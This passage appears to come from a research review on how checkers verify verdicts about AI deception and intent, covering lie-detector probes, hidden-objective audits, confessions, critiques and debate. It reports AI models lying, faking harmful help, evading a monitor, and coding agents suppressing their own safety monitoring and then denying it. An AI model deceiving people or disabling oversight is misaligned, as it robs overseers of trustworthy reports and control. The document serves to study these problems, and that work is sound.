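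It is hard, for instance, to tell a strategy from a reflex. A dog that whines at the door may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining gets it into the garden. An experimenter could test this by watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. Smith and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a model summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to get past the monitor, or it may only have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities, and the summaries could look the same either way.

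Role-play is also hard to rule out. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents beneath the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the documents were secure, which MASK would count as dishonest. But it described its rigid posture and steady gaze too, as if it were writing a thriller. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to write such prompts, it commonly named AI safety researchers.

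Sometimes a prompt seems to change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very difficult to convince Gemini otherwise. But when Gemini had adopted a character for MASK, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. If Gemini really did come to believe it was Qwen, its false answer was sincere.

In another test, the user told the model that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question about viruses would help build a bioweapon, and asked it to reply with only a letter. Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Someone who wanted to deceive the user would have left out the explanation.

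Smith and colleagues trace these problems to how people infer mental states. Someone who knows any two of the three things, a creature's beliefs, desires and actions, can often infer the third. People have a fair idea of what a dog wants, so they can infer what it believes from what it does. This is harder with a language model because its beliefs shift with the prompt, nobody is sure what it wants, if anything, and its only actions in an ordinary conversation are more statements. There may be no fact about exactly what it believes, in which case some questions about its honesty have no right answer.

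They consider five ways round the problem and find each useful but insufficient.

| Workaround | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|
| Look for any statement the model believes is false, whether or not it means to deceive | Researchers still have to establish what it believes |
| Take labels from the reasoning trace | Deception that the model doesn't write down counts as honesty |
| Train a known belief into a model | The training may have produced a habit instead of a belief |
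| Study apparent deception in realistic use | Each case has more possible explanations |
| Train detectors on simple lies and hope that they also catch strategic ones | Nobody can test this without examples of strategic deception |

It may still be possible to establish deception. Agents that act in the world give better evidence than chatbots, because their actions can contradict what they say. In other cases, a checker can carefully vary the situation and see how the model responds, as with the dog. But rerunning a conversation in a dozen versions to decide whether one sentence was a lie is probably more work than making the original judgement.

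### Detectors tested on models with verified beliefs

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to build better examples. They count a false statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, even if the model doesn't mean to deceive anyone, so their results are more relevant to what a model believes than to what it intends.

Researchers trained 13 models to hold a secret and deny it. One model believed that its user was a woman. When the user asked it to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery on the corner" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb and gave the user's gender as the reason in its reasoning trace. When the user asked directly whether it thought they were male or female, it reasoned that it knew the user was female and should deny this, and then did so.

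To verify the beliefs, Cooney and colleagues discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of them. The models could have memorised such reasoning from their training, so the researchers also checked whether the beliefs affected unfamiliar tasks. Models with a secret about gender acted on it in 60% of these tasks when built on Qwen 3.5, and in 78% when built on the newer Qwen 3.6. Models trained to do badly at mathematics in English reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new mathematics questions.

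The researchers acknowledge that this procedure is partly circular. Showing that a model believes what it denies is already a form of lie detection, so the collection includes only lies that someone could detect by reading the reasoning.

Three of the four detectors the study compared don't read the reasoning. They did well when a prompt told the model to lie but badly on the models trained to lie. The table gives their median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared. Guessing scores 0.50.

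| Detector | What it uses | Prompted lies | Trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | How strongly the model leans towards yes or no on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector was an LLM judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read each model's reasoning as well as its answer. It scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie, but the researchers had selected those cases because their reasoning was revealing. A model whose reasoning didn't reveal its secret would be much harder for this judge to catch.

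The Apollo probe failed partly because of poor calibration. On the trained liars, it still scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer about 75% of the time. But the researchers had set its threshold on ordinary text, and that threshold no longer separated lies from honest answers. As with ratings of harm, it may be easier to judge which of two statements is more suspicious than whether one of them is a lie.

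Across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, all four detectors were more accurate at detecting lies told by more capable models (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between accuracy and the lying model's general ability). That is encouraging, but all of these lies were prompted, and the models had not been told to keep evidence of lying out of their reasoning.

People are poor lie detectors too. In a 2006 review of many experiments, Bond and DePaulo found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Two of the detectors did no better on trained liars. The judge that read the reasoning did much better, but the people in the experiments had no such access to the speakers' thoughts.

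An accuracy of 0.82 is still low for a monitor, because most statements are honest. If 10 of 1,000 statements are lies and a detector correctly classifies 82% of both the lies and the honest statements, it flags about 8 lies and 178 honest statements. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, although they might help as one of several auditing tools.

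### More access and new kinds of lie

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much an auditor gains from seeing inside a model. They trained probes on replies from four open models instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. Some probes received only the text, while others also received word probabilities or the activations of one or more layers. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random lie above a random honest reply, where 0.50 is chance.

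Most of the benefit came from the layer of activations nearest the output. It raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes with that layer and 100 example replies scored 0.92 on average, slightly better than probes with 3,000 examples but no activations (0.90). Probes with both the layer and the 3,000 examples scored 0.98. An outside checker might therefore need far less access than companies are worried about giving.

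However, the probes did much worse on kinds of lie not seen in training. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On questions where models gave wrong answers to users who said they meant harm, the score was about 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. More training data usually made the probes slightly worse on new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned to recognise signs of the instruction to deceive, which other lies lack.

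Bad labels may also explain some of the drop. The questions with near-chance scores come from the same family as the bioweapon question that Gemma answered wrongly and then explained, and Cooney and colleagues also found unreliable labels in that family. If some of these "lies" aren't lies, even a perfect detector would score badly on them. This is the problem Smith and colleagues warned about, because a bad score could mean either that the detector failed or that the labels were wrong.

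### False answers that look like harmful ones

A checker sometimes can't judge whether a response is harmful without first judging whether it is honest. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found that some models respond to dangerous requests with fake help. In one example, QwQ-32B described how to synthesise chemicals called Neuroxin-9 and Cyanide-12, neither of which exists. An LLM judge would call this harmful compliance and could cite the instructions as evidence. A checker who read those instructions without knowing chemistry would probably uphold the wrong verdict.

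The researchers told more than 80 models to produce harmless answers that looked harmful, and scored the results with widely used judges of harmful output. The fakes fooled all the judges, including two designed to distinguish real help from mere compliance. More capable models produced more convincing fakes.

Probes did better than the judges. On three models with 32 billion parameters, they flagged over 99% of the fake answers and less than 5% of answers to ordinary requests. But a probe could get this result just by detecting that the requests were dangerous, so a second test used mathematics problems rewritten around harmful topics, whose answers anyone could check. It compared a model's correct answers with wrong answers the model gave after being told to deceive, on problems it could otherwise solve. For QwQ-32B, the probe scored 96% on F1, a measure that combines missed lies and false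 alarms. GPT-5 scored the same when it read the model's reasoning.

The probes were much less reliable on smaller models, and they failed on models whose written reasoning didn't reflect how they reached their answers. So a checker can't count on activations to make up for a misleading reasoning trace.

### Finding a planted goal and testing a proposed one

Researchers can create test cases for intent with known answers by training a goal or behaviour into a model and asking auditors to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how training rewarded it and to hide this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of four human teams discovered the objective. The team that failed could only converse with the model through an ordinary interface, while a team with the model's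 weights and training data succeeded.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* offers the most suggestive comparison between finding a goal and testing for one. An AI agent that investigated the same model found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings. In 88% of runs, a different agent, given a description of a behaviour, built a test that distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it.

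The tasks weren't equivalent, so the gap in favour of checking may not be as wide as it looks. The tests covered many behaviours, some of them easy to provoke, while the investigators had to find one well-hidden objective. A guess is also more likely to be right when telling two groups of models apart than when naming one objective of the many a model might have.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They gave an investigator agent ten guesses per model. It named the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. They say that verifying whether evidence supports a hypothesis is easy and generating the right hypothesis is hard, but they didn't measure how easy verification is.

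Some of their own cases suggest that verification isn't always easy. One model became increasingly cheerful as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery. A tool that altered models' activations to push them towards honesty made them admit to misconduct they hadn't been trained to commit. Agents followed up these false leads and succeeded in only 22.3% of runs.

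Experimenters could use the same set-up to measure the gap properly. The scoring counts a run as a success if any of the ten guesses is right, so the agent never has to choose among them. Experimenters could give a checker the ten guesses with the evidence for each, and measure how often it picks the right one and how often it picks one when all ten are wrong.

The best evidence that testing is easier comes from Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. Their test works as follows:

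1. The auditor names a suspected behaviour and collects a few hundred blatant examples of it.
2. The auditor trains the model on these examples but lets only a small part of the trainable parameters change, usually 3–25%.
3. The auditor measures how strongly the model picks up the behaviour, and compares this with a control model or with unrelated behaviours.

A model that already has a hidden behaviour should need less training to show it openly than a model without it. Kane and colleagues tested this idea on five pairs of models, where one model in each pair misbehaved only if its instructions said that nobody would review its replies. Ten ways of prompting the models to reveal themselves couldn't tell the two models in a pair apart. Comparing how much training each model needed did so for all five pairs, although the auditor's examples never mentioned the lack of review.

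The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it rage at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters, false claims reached 64% of the level that full training produced, while the other two behaviours reached 0%.

So an auditor who suspects the right behaviour can sometimes confirm it without finding the circumstances that trigger it. But the auditor must already have a suspicion to test, and each one requires its own training runs. The test may also confirm a guess that is only nearly right. It gave a positive result for a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation when the examples instead promoted the rapid release of powerful AI. Such results are useful for finding problems, but a checker who has to decide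 between two similar goals would need a more precise test.

These tests also reveal a model's tendencies, but a verdict on intent is usually about a particular act. A model that tends to invent results may still have made an honest mistake in a particular report. And a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that develops by itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can depend heavily on how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether those results carry over to natural behaviours.

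### Striking excerpts

Verdicts on intent often come with a memorable excerpt from a transcript. Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers mostly wrote down the most impressive moments, such as when Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned sign language, first saw a swan and signed "water bird". People took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings, but the researchers seldom asked how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

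Summerfield and colleagues think some work on AI scheming repeats these mistakes. In one well-known experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs, then gave it a chance to disable oversight. A model that did so may be pursuing a goal of its own or just following an emphatic instruction. Summerfield and colleagues recommend control conditions and a clearly stated alternative explanation. They accept that scheming is possible and worth taking seriously.

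Anyone checking a verdict about intent needs to see how the agent behaves without the supposed motive, as well as the evidence the judge quotes. Suppose a judge says that an agent sabotaged a rival's software to win a contest, and quotes the six runs out of 2,000 in which it deleted the rival's files. The checker can confirm all six quotations. But if the agent also deletes files in five of 2,000 runs with no rival, the verdict has almost no support.

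### Asking the model to confess

OpenAI has tried to make honesty easier to check by training models to report their own misconduct. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that gives its normal answer and then, on request, a separate confession. The confession lists what the instructions required and whether the answer complied. A second model rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting to a violation never reduces the reward for the original answer.

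In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)", but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it wrote that the first sentence didn't seem to have 12 words. This is useful to a checker because anyone can verify it by counting the words in that sentence.

The model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases, averaged over tests designed to provoke misconduct. This appears to be a share of all responses, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. For example, if the model broke its instructions in 20% of responses, it would have concealed or missed 22% of its violations.

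The method assumes that telling the truth is usually easier for a model than inventing a consistent story that convinces the judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei made a similar assumption about debate. In one experiment that supports the method's assumption, OpenAI deliberately trained the model with a weak judge. The model learned to fool the judge with its main answers, but its confessions to the same judge became more accurate.

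Nearly all the missed violations happened because the model was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions can't correct these errors, since the model reports only what it believes it did. They are also less useful for intent than for broken instructions, because a checker can't verify by counting words that a model wanted to mislead the user. A model might also give up some reward to keep a goal hidden, and the experiments, which OpenAI calls a proof of concept, don't rule this out.

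### Two agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened the systems that monitor them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) explains that one agent had instructions not to post messages in a workplace chat, and extended this to suppressing safety alerts. The other removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then denied it when the user asked.

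The code is enough to show that this denial was false. It was probably a lie if the agent still knew what it had done. The agent had earlier interpreted a loosely worded instruction as permission to drop the monitor, but an agent can lose track of earlier steps in a long task, so the false answer alone doesn't show whether it lied.

It is even less clear why the agents weakened the monitoring. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes two possibilities, that the agents were overzealous in following instructions or that they have a particular tendency to evade monitoring. OpenAI plans to compare the agents' behaviour in matched situations, rerun them from the same point and examine their activations. A matched test could, for example, replace the monitor with a harmless logging tool. If the agents removed the logging tool just as often, overzealousness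 would be the better explanation. OpenAI has more access to these agents than almost any outside checker would get, and it still said, "we don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior".

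## Whether written critiques help a checker catch wrong verdicts

A checker with hundreds of pages of logs to read can easily miss the line that proves a verdict wrong, and a critique can point to it. A critique can also describe a flaw that doesn't exist, and a checker who believes it may overturn a correct verdict. Critiques can therefore raise both the correction rate and the false-overturn rate, but an experiment that counts only the real flaws people find doesn't measure the second. Most experiments have used summaries, code, exam questions or factual claims, and none of those tasks involves judging whether an AI system did harm, lied or meant to deceive.

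### Real flaws and invented ones

Much of this research builds on an experiment by Saunders and colleagues. Annotators looked for flaws in summaries of stories and articles, either unaided or with up to eight model-written critiques. With the critiques, they found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer.

People who read many critiques may accept some bad ones. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had some annotators write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw and then judge the flaws other people reported. People found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. The share of reported flaws that the summary's writer considered valid hardly changed (73% without critiques and 71% with them).

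If a careless reader would judge such a summary to have no flaws, the rise from 27% to 45% is a rise in the correction rate. The share of reports that were valid held steady, but people with help reported more flaws in total, so they also made more invalid reports. The published averages imply about 0.39 invalid reports per summary with help and 0.23 without. A false-overturn rate can't be calculated from this test because every summary in it had a flaw. On ordinary summaries written by the model, annotators reported flaws in 78% with help and 54% without, but it's unclear how many of the extra summaries were actually flawed.

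Critiques may not be easier to judge than answers. Annotators agreed on which of two critiques was better about 75% of the time, no more often than they agreed about summaries.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and rated critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program.

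CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial problems than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues found that models that reported more nonexistent bugs tended to catch more real ones, since a longer list of complaints is more likely to include any particular bug. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, often by deleting comments, they caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

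Another test of CriticGPT comes closer to checking verdicts. CriticGPT reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases decided the problem substantially lowered the rating. Contractors who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques rated them that poorly only 6% of the time.

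"Flawless" is a judgement of an AI system's output, but of its general quality rather than of harm, honesty or intent. The comparison probably overstates how much the critiques helped, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had picked out, which may already have been worse. McAleese and colleagues also had no correct ratings to compare with, so the 24% will include errors that the critiques exposed but may also include sound ratings that contractors abandoned because of a critique.

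Researchers have since paid more attention to this kind of damage. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a "regression rate", which is how often a correct program becomes incorrect on revision and is close to a false-overturn rate. According to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025), OpenAI uses a successor to CriticGPT to review every change to its internal code, and over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. But those reactions can't reflect bugs that both the developers and the reviewer missed, and Trębacz warns that developers may come to rely on the reviewer too much. The same model also writes code, so when reviewing it may miss the kinds of errors it makes when writing.

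### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't describe

A critique can help only if the model can put the problem into words. To measure whether models do this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question, then compared three ways of choosing between them.

- **G** (generation) is the average quality of a single answer, with no selection.
- **D** (discrimination) is the quality of the answer chosen when the model itself rates which of the two is less likely to be flawed.
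- **C** (critique) is the quality of the answer chosen when the model writes a critique of each, a person decides whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins.

All three are on the same scale, so the differences between them are meaningful.

| Gap | Calculation | Meaning if positive | Meaning if negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD | D − G | The model can tell which of its answers is worse | Its ratings favour the worse answer |
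| GC | C − G | Its critiques help a person choose the better answer | Its critiques lead a person to the worse answer |
| CD | D − C | The model detects flaws that it doesn't convincingly describe | A person with its critiques chooses better than the model's own ratings do |

On one of the scales, a random choice scores 50% and a perfect choice scores 75%. Suppose a model's ratings score 62% and its critiques score 57%. Then the GD gap is 12 points, the GC gap is 7 and the CD gap is 5. The critiques are useful, but they don't give the reader all the information about quality that the model's ratings reflect.

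The GD and GC gaps were positive except where a model couldn't do the task at all. The CD gap depended on the task. It was positive for summaries and for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which a critique has to name a condition that the answer breaks. It was negative for adding six-digit numbers and for RACE, a set of reading comprehension questions. A negative gap is possible because a model can name a flaw it is unsure about and leave the person to check it, whereas its own rating gets no such help. (In the puzzles and sums, a program stood in for the person.)

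For summaries, the CD gap was about the same in large and small models, so Saunders and colleagues found no sign that larger models were getting better at describing the flaws they detect. They suggest that a model might detect a flaw it can't describe by, for example, recognising the writing style of an annotator whose summaries are often bad and guessing that this one is bad too. Similarly, a model might associate a smooth tone with false reports and rate a report as suspicious without knowing which sentence is false. A checker who acts only on stated flaws would let that report pass. The checker could instead trust the rating, but would have no specific claim to verify.

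Sometimes a model fails to mention a flaw because nobody asked it to look for one. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) tested 15 models on questions that rested on a false premise. The models generally pointed out the problem far more often when instructed to look for errors. Without that instruction, OpenAI's o4-mini did so only 4.0% of the time. Better instructions can fix this, but they won't help a model that can't put the flaw into words.

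*RealCritic* (2025) shows that a model can correctly call a solution wrong but give a poor critique of it. An earlier benchmark had counted every critique with the right conclusion as good. A developer who tests critics that way could end up with a model that correctly labels a response dishonest but quotes a true sentence as evidence.

### Judging critiques instead of writing them

If reading a critique is easier than finding the flaw, judging a critique may be easier than writing one. Wen and colleagues designed their exam experiment to test this. In the last stage, people criticised two critiques. The table compares their accuracy with that of the best majority vote from an earlier stage, given the same total effort.

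| Exam | Best earlier-stage vote | Critique of critiques | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 86.6% | 90.6% | 4.0 |
| English (CET-6) | 60.8% | 60.9% | 0.2 |
| Chinese | 84.4% | 84.4% | 0.0 |
| Figure reasoning | 78.1% | 79.7% | 1.6 |
| Civil service | 84.9% | 85.9% | 1.0 |

Each exam had 64 questions, so one question is worth 1.6 points. Outside mathematics, the extra level gained at most one question over a vote. But criticising critiques took less time per question than criticising answers in four of the five exams, and in Chinese the time fell from 13.9 to 10.3 minutes. Wen and colleagues tried a third level of critique on two exams, and it raised accuracy by two more questions in mathematics and four in English.

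The study scored only each participant's final answer, so it doesn't show how often people recognised a bad critique, which a checker of verdicts has to do. Participants may have improved mainly because they had several worked solutions to choose from.

Wen and colleagues then used answers and critiques from two Qwen2.5 models in place of the earlier human work. They used exam questions that the models answered better than the participants did.

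| Exam and model | Person alone | With AI answers | With AI critiques too | With AI critiques of critiques too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers. Adding critiques helped in three of the four cases, and adding critiques of critiques made people less accurate in three of the four. People were still usually more accurate than the AI work they were judging, by up to 8.6 points, which is encouraging for oversight. But the study excluded every question that a model always got right or always got wrong. On the remaining questions, a wrong answer often appeared next to a right one, so readers could tell from the disagreement that an answer might be wrong.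 They would not have this clue if a judge made the same mistake every time.

The models themselves were poor at critiquing critiques. When Gemma 2 9B compared two pieces of work that were both right, it abandoned the right answer 35.7% of the time at the first level of critique, 10.2% at the second and 7.2% at the third. When both were wrong, it found the right answer 13.6%, 4.8% and 2.7% of the time. Both rates fell at each level, so the model was deferring more to the answer its inputs shared. At the third level, its checks would lower accuracy if more than about 27% of the verdicts its inputs agreed on were already right. Gemma 2 9B is small and old by current standards, and newer models may do much better. The same calculation would show whether their checks improve accuracy.

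### Checkers who already know the verdict

A checker has to know the verdict, and knowing it can distort the check. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and to give it too much weight, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how this bias affects people who know that an AI system is usually right.

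In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They made a guess, discussed the question with a chatbot, and answered again. The chatbot was right on three of the four questions. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% if they had always accepted the chatbot's answer.

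These figures give a rough estimate of both rates. The chatbot was wrong once per participant, and participants corrected 72 of those 192 errors, a correction rate of 37.5%. To finish at 71%, they must have abandoned about 18% of the chatbot's right answers. That is above the break-even rate of 12.5%, so their checks introduced more errors than they fixed.

The corrections were partly luck, since in 20 of the 72 cases the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. Recchia and colleagues expect these methods to work badly on a model that deceives competently, because it would keep its answers consistent. Half of the participants had read arguments for both answers before the conversation. This helped them when the chatbot was wrong but didn't significantly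 improve their overall accuracy.

The second study gave people more time and better resources. For each of 48 questions, 106 participants read an answer from GPT-4 with its reasoning and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. They scored 73%, and those without the list scored 74%. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers than before, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people who confirmed any claim in an answer took this as support for its conclusion.

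Experts thought that only about 40% of the points in GPT-4's lists would lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction, so better lists might have helped more. Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They scored 73%, the same as people who had GPT-4's answer, its reasons and its list. This is close to a direct comparison of checking a verdict with judging the question afresh, and checking had no advantage. But the group of ten was too small to support a firm conclusion, and Recchia and colleagues hadn't assigned people to it at random. Two of its members scored higher than all 106 people in the main study, and two scored below 60%.

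People in the exam experiments probably gained so much more from other people's work partly because they could do many of the questions themselves. Participants in the mathematics test got two-thirds right unaided, whereas those in the chatbot study did only slightly better than chance. Recchia and colleagues found signs of the same thing when they reanalysed a well-known 2022 experiment, in which people with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and people alone. On factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the chatbot were less often right. Many may have succeeded by answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answer to the rest.

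However, checkers don't always defer too much. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who review requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when the other side never responds. Reviewers accepted some of the assistant's mistakes but caught most of them, and its correct recommendations helped more than its mistakes hurt. The reviewers checked one legal requirement at a time, which is much more like checking whether a reply breaks a specific written rule than like deciding what an agent was trying to do.

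Whether a checker catches a wrong verdict also depends on how much of the verdict they see. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind that searched the web and rated sentences from Gemini's replies as accurate or inaccurate. People then rated the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, where its ratings were right only 60.5% of the time. Different groups saw different parts of the AI's work. In the table, a person who disagrees with the AI's rating counts as overturning it, even if they never saw that rating.

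| What people saw | Correction rate | False-overturn rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the fact-checker | 61.5% | 28.7% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 64.0% | 20.7% |
| Evidence, reasoning and ratings | Significantly lower than with no help | 14% |

People who saw the reasoning and ratings kept more of the right ratings, but they also kept more of the wrong ones, so their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. People who saw only the evidence kept more of the right ratings without becoming worse at catching the wrong ones. For verdicts on AI systems, this suggests giving the checker the relevant passages from the log first and holding back the judge's conclusion. The judge would still choose the passages, though, and could mislead the checker by leaving out those that support an innocent explanation.

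A later group from the same pool of raters had become better at the task with practice, and showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the full reasoning with ratings and a confidence score made them less accurate than having no help. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether a form of help still works.

Jain and colleagues got their best result by using people only where the fact-checker was unsure. The fact-checker alone rated 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly. Replacing its 280 least confident ratings with the majority vote of people who had the evidence raised accuracy to 91.3%. This method avoids much of the harm people can do by overturning a good judge's correct verdicts, because they don't review the verdicts it is most confident about. But it works only if the judge tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

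### Help with spotting deception

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried similar methods on a wider range of tasks, including three sets of items on deception, which are much closer to verdicts on AI systems than summaries or exam questions are. In some, people had to decide whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously in a conversation, and in others they had to spot sabotage by an AI agent.

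On the deception items, GPT-5-mini's confidence did not predict whether it was right, so sending its least confident verdicts to people would have been no better than sending a random selection. This is a serious obstacle to using Jain and colleagues' method for honesty and intent, at least with that model.

Xu and colleagues tested two kinds of help on the items from all the tasks where GPT-5-mini was least confident. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. When the model's answer was right, the help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points, so they overturned fewer right answers. When it was wrong, the gain was only 5.3 points and not statistically significant, so there was no clear improvement in how many wrong answers they corrected. They also tended to favour the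 first suggestion even when the second was correct.

The other kind of help split each question into smaller ones, and people answered those on which the model had low confidence. This improved accuracy on several reading and knowledge tasks but not on any of the three sets of deception items. GPT-5-mini had divided up the topic of the conversation instead of the question about the AI's behaviour. If the AI in the conversation was giving gardening advice, people answered questions about gardening but none about whether the AI was being deceptive. This part of the study had about 30 deception items, so the result is only suggestive, and a better prompt might fix the problem.

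People tended to spot social manipulation and the warning signs of everyday fraud, while the model tended to catch technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. A critique could combine these strengths by pointing out a suspicious command that a person would otherwise have overlooked. Xu and colleagues didn't test such critiques.

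## Whether debate leads a judge to the right verdict

A critique describes what may be wrong with a verdict, but the checker has to notice any mistakes in the critique without help. Debate adds an opponent with a reason to point out those mistakes.

Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a customer that a fare is non-refundable, and an LLM judge returns the verdict "dishonest". A debate about this verdict could work as follows:

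1. An experimenter assigns one model to argue that the chatbot was dishonest and another to argue that it wasn't. In "open" versions, a debater can choose its own side.
2. Both debaters write a short opening. In a simultaneous debate neither sees the other's opening first, while in a sequential debate the second speaker reads the first speaker's argument before replying.
3. They answer each other for a fixed number of rounds, often two or three. Some experimenters let the judge ask questions.
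4. A judge, usually a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a side.
5. The experimenter compares the judge's choice with the correct answer.

The judge in step 4 acts as a checker. To test whether the debate helped, experimenters compare the judge's accuracy after the debate with the accuracy of a judge working alone or after consultancy, where a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right about half the time.

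### Why beating consultancy proves little

The comparison with the judge alone matters more, because consultancy can leave a judge worse off than no advice. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people whether claims about COVID-19 were true. GPT-4o acted as the debaters and consultants, and the participants answered before and after each session. The table splits the consultancy sessions by whether the consultant argued for the right answer.

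| Help | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, all | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Consultant arguing for the right answer | 218 | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| Consultant arguing for the wrong answer | 230 | 60.9% | 37.4% |

Judges' accuracy was ten points higher with debate than with consultancy, but this gap depends on how often the experimenters assigned the consultant a false answer to defend. If the consultant had argued for the right answer 80% of the time and judges had reacted in the same way, their accuracy with consultancy would have been about 74.6%, higher than with debate. AI models that choose their own answers are often right much more than half the time, so consultancy with assigned answers is an artificially weak baseline.

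The gain of 6.9 points over people's own first answers is better evidence for debate. The published figures imply that people with mainstream views about the pandemic corrected about the same share of their wrong answers after a debate (43%) as after a consultancy (42%). But they abandoned only 13% of their right answers after a debate, compared with 36% after a consultancy. An opponent who can answer misleading arguments seems to help judges keep their right answers, which is what a checker of mostly correct verdicts needs.

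However, Rahman and colleagues gave the debaters reference sources that the judges didn't have, so some of the gain may have come from the sources rather than the argument about them. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, people shown evidence without argument also became better at keeping correct ratings. A third group in the COVID-19 study, given the sources but no debaters, would have shown how much the debate added.

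### Evidence that the judge can't see

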